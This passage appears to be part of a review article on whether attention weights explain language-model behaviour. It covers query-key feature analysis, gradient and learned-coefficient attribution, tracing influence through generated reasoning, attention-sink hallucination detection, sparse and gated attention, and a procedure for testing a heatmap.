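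$$s \approx \sum_{a,b} u_a\, w_b\; f_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, f_b$$

Here $u_a$ is the strength of feature $f_a$ at the position that collects information, $w_b$ is the strength of feature $f_b$ at the position that supplies it, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Other terms cover constant biases and anything the features don't reproduce.

Suppose "Sally" has a score of 4.5, of which 1.5 comes from a feature for names in general and 3 from a feature for names of aunts and uncles. If ten other tokens have a score of 0, "Sally" gets a weight of 0.90. Without the second feature, the score is 1.5 and the weight falls to 0.31.

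Kamath and colleagues found these two kinds of feature in the heads that copied "Sally". They removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys of 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, without changing the values. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. When they held the attention weights of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

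In another experiment, the model was asked either whether a banana is yellow or whether it is red. One set of heads linked the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads moved attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A heatmap averaged over all heads could show the same link between the colour and "banana" in both cases, even though the answers are opposite.

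The method explains scores but not weights, because a token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for the important competing tokens by hand. Their examples are case studies of single prompts, and in some of them the part that the features could not reproduce hid earlier steps. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space of queries and keys into a small number of interpretable components without relying on a list of features for every hidden state. In this account too, high scores arise when features in the query and the key align.

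### Multiplying weights by gradients

A simple way to turn attention weights into an importance measure is to multiply each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Eggen and colleagues derive this from a linear approximation of the model. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and *g* is the logit as a function of one head's weights, then

$$g(A) \approx \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

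In the simple classifier with one attention layer, multiplying each token's attention weight by its gradient gives the token's exact contribution to the score, such as 0.6 for "good service" and −0.9 for "horrible garbage". Unlike raw attention, the product has a sign that shows whether a token raises or lowers the score, which helps explain why versions of it did best in the faithfulness violation test. In a transformer, the product only approximates the effect of setting a weight to zero, because a gradient describes small changes and this change may be large.

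Eggen and colleagues, like Barkan and colleagues before them, ignore negative gradients to show only what promotes the chosen output. A phrase that counts against that output, such as "horrible garbage", therefore gets the same score as a word that has no effect.

They compute Shapley values from these products to save time. Exact values based on the model's output would require running the model on every subset of the tokens, which is over a million runs for a 20-token text. The attention products need only one forward and one backward pass. In the simplest of their three variants, however, the value of a group of tokens is the sum of its members' products. Each token therefore adds the same amount to every group, and its Shapley value is just its original product. Variants that also count interactions between tokens can give different results.

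### Learning which heads to trust

The method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, AT2, learns one coefficient for each head in five steps:

1. Take a set of prompts with the model's responses, and divide each prompt into sources, which may be tokens or sentences.
2. For each prompt, remove a random half or so of the sources by blocking all attention to them, and record the new probability of the original response. Repeat this 32 times.
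3. For each source *i*, add up the weights that a head gives to its tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. Call this $a_{\ell h}(i)$ for head *h* in layer *ℓ*.
4. Give each source the score

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\; a_{\ell h}(i)$$

5. Adjust the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ until the summed scores of the sources that remain predict the recorded probabilities as well as possible.

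For example, suppose one head gives two sentences weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging the heads ranks the second sentence higher, with 0.45 against 0.35. If the removals instead give the first head a coefficient of 2 and the other only 0.1, the scores become 1.21 and 0.28, and the first sentence ranks higher.

Training on 2,000 prompts takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times, but the coefficients then work for new prompts without further removals. Computing the scores for a new response takes less than half the time of a single run.

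Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They measured how far the response's probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and gradients, and came close to methods that fit a separate model to each response with up to 256 removals. AT2's advantage over averaged attention was especially clear on Phi-3.5-mini. When asked for a player's shortest field goal in a report on a football match, Phi-3.5-mini listed his three field-goal distances. Averaged attention gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 highlighted text related to the distances. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the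 task itself.

Ju and colleagues' objection to removal tests applies here, because AT2 trains on the same kind of removal that the tests use. This overlap makes the comparison with gradients less fair, but it is not a problem for a user who wants to know what would happen if the model could not attend to a sentence, which is how Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence.

AT2 also adds up the sources' separate effects, so it cannot represent a case where either of two sentences would be enough for the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that if a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to tokens that support either word, and the weights do not show which of those tokens supported the word it wrote.

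### Tracing an answer through the model's own text

When a model writes out its reasoning, the final answer may depend mostly on the sentences it has just written. An importance measure that looks only at the answer's direct links to the prompt will then miss much of the prompt's influence. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the influence back through the generated text. (Kamath and colleagues use the term "attribution graph" for something else, a map of connections between features inside the model.)

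Suppose a prompt contains three statements: each box holds 4 pens, Anna has 3 boxes, and she gives away 2 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". An importance measure might attribute the first line equally to the first two statements, and the second line 70 per cent to the first line and 30 per cent to the last statement. The first two statements have no influence on the answer if we count only direct links, but they get 35 per cent each if we split the first line's 70 per cent equally between them.

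Walker and Ewetz do this for texts of any length. They apply an importance measure to each generated sentence, set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest so that each sentence's scores sum to 1. If *A* is the resulting table, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A\,(I - A)^{-1}$$

They tested this with several importance measures, including attention weights multiplied by integrated gradients. For the results in the table, they removed the prompt's sentences in order of importance and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. Lower figures mean a faster drop, and so a better ranking. The prompts came from MorehopQA, a dataset of questions that require several steps of reasoning.

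| Importance measure | Llama 3 8B, direct links | Llama 3 8B, traced | Qwen 3 8B, direct links | Qwen 3 8B, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Removing sentences | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

Tracing helped in every faithfulness comparison that Walker and Ewetz made. Multiplying integrated gradients by attention gave almost the same results as integrated gradients alone, and slightly worse results after tracing. Removing each sentence and measuring the effect worked best, but this method has an advantage because the test removes sentences in the same way.

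Like attention rollout, the tracing also cannot account for evidence against an answer, because it sets negative scores to zero. Walker and Ewetz describe the tracing as an abstraction of how influence spreads, not an account of the model's internal computation. They did not compare it with AT2 or similar methods, so it is unclear which would do better on long reasoning.

### Predicting errors from attention

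A classifier can use attention weights even if nobody interprets them. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) describes one that predicts whether a model's answer is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the input. The classifier is a logistic regression trained on sink scores. A token's sink score in a given head is the average weight it receives from later positions, and the classifier uses only the few highest scores from each head, sorted by size.

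Binkowski and colleagues tested the detector on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of factual questions, reading comprehension and mathematics. In most settings, it separated hallucinations from correct answers better than other attention-based detectors. They also show that one of those detectors, which uses eigenvalues of a graph built from the attention weights, in effect measures each token's sink score minus its attention to itself.

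Attention patterns can predict a model's errors without explaining them. Difficult questions might cause both unusual attention patterns and wrong answers, in which case changing the attention would not correct the answers. The detector also discards each token's position and identity when it sorts the scores, so it can flag an answer as probably wrong but cannot show which words caused the error.

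Binkowski and colleagues found that the detector relied mostly on sinks with large value vectors, which can strongly affect a head's output. They say this does not establish causality and intervention experiments are still needed. The study of retrieval heads offers some indirect support for a causal link. When models hallucinated in the hidden-sentence test, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, and masking those heads produced hallucinations. That result concerns a few heads and one kind of error, so it does not show why the detector works on mathematics problems.

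A detector used as a warning system may only need to work on new answers like those it will check in use. A developer would have to test it again after changing the model or the type of question, because the correlation may not hold.

### Can models be built with more informative weights?

A softmax gives every token some weight, and one possible remedy is to force most weights to zero. Sparsemax does this by choosing the non-negative weights that sum to 1 and are closest to the scores themselves. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0, so the heatmap highlights a single token.

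Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether sparse attention heatmaps are better explanations. They trained LSTMs and small transformers on IMDb, SST and 20 Newsgroups, and used gradients to measure how many input words influenced each hidden state. Their scale runs from 0, where a single word has all the influence, to 1, where all words have equal influence. For the LSTM on IMDb, the average was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. A sparse heatmap may therefore pick out one hidden state, but that state still contains information from much of the review.

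Sparser attention also agreed less with importance measures on IMDb, and Meister and colleagues suggest this is because a model pushed to use fewer hidden states spreads information differently among them. They also conclude that sparser attention made the importance of the input words more evenly distributed, but the correlations they print are negative, which by their own definitions would mean the opposite. They cite a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity did help with a different measure of explanation. Meister and colleagues tested small classifiers, so their experiment gives a reason to doubt that sparsity helps but does not rule it out for language models.

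A 2026 proposal leaves the weights as they are and adds a second number for each token. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, argue that information can be relevant to a query without being useful for the prediction. A passage may resemble a question closely and still not contain the answer. Their method, Warrant, multiplies each weighted value by a gate that depends on both the query and the key:

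$$o_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j \qquad\quad g_{ij} = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma\big(\psi(q_i, k_j)\big)$$

Here ψ is a small learned network, σ maps its output to between 0 and 1, and λ, normally 0.05, is the smallest value the gate can take. The products $g_{ij}\alpha_{ij}$ need not sum to 1, so the model can reduce one item's contribution without giving its share to the others. The gates in models such as Qwen3-Next act on a head's output after the head has mixed the values, so they cannot adjust each token's contribution separately.

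Yu and Ha trained a RoBERTa model to select passages that support the answer to a question. Its gates averaged 0.89 for supporting passages, 0.51 for misleading ones and 0.47 for random ones, although they weren't directly trained to distinguish them. Plotting each weight multiplied by its gate should therefore be somewhat more informative than plotting the weights alone. The gates improved performance only slightly. Mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a supporting passage is always ranked first, was 0.914, compared with 0.911 for the same model with its gates fixed at 1. In some other tasks, the gates made no difference or reduced performance.

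Yu and Ha designed the gates to improve predictions and did not test them as explanations. The product of weight and gate still omits the value vector and can never be negative. An average gate of 0.51 lets through about half of a misleading passage's contribution. Neither sparse weights nor gates account for the information from other tokens that a hidden state already contains.

### How to check a heatmap

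Suppose a bank rejects a loan application and shows the applicant or an auditor an attention heatmap in which "debt" is the brightest word. The applicant or auditor can check the heatmap in four steps.

1. State the claim so that it could turn out to be false. "This head gave 'debt' a weight of 0.12" is a reading from the model and needs no further test. "The model rejected the application because of the debt" implies that the rejection would become less likely if the debt were different. Ask which head or average the picture shows, and how many other pictures someone looked at before choosing it.

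2. Compare the weight with what one would expect anyway. In a text of 50 tokens, equal weights would be 0.02 each, so 0.12 looks high. But if the same head gives about 0.11 to that position in most applications, the heatmap says little about this one. Include approved applications in the comparison, because "debt" may be just as bright there. If the developer can retrain the model with other random seeds, check whether the word stays bright, and whether a version with equal weights makes the same decisions.

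3. Account for the value vectors and for sinks. Multiply each weight by its value vector and any gate, and check whether the result points with or against the head's output, as contribution weights do. Treat a bright first token, full stop or patch of empty background as a likely sink until a test shows otherwise.

4. Intervene. Replace "debt" with a neutral word, then try masking it, and record the change in the logit each time. Do the same with several words that are dark on the heatmap. To test a claim about the head itself, change its weights or output as well, and hold the other heads' weights fixed in a second run to see whether they were compensating. If the logit for rejection falls by 1.5 without "debt" and by about 0.1 without a typical dark word, there is good evidence that the word mattered in this application. If both fall by 0.1, the applicant should not spend a year paying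 off the debt on the strength of the heatmap.
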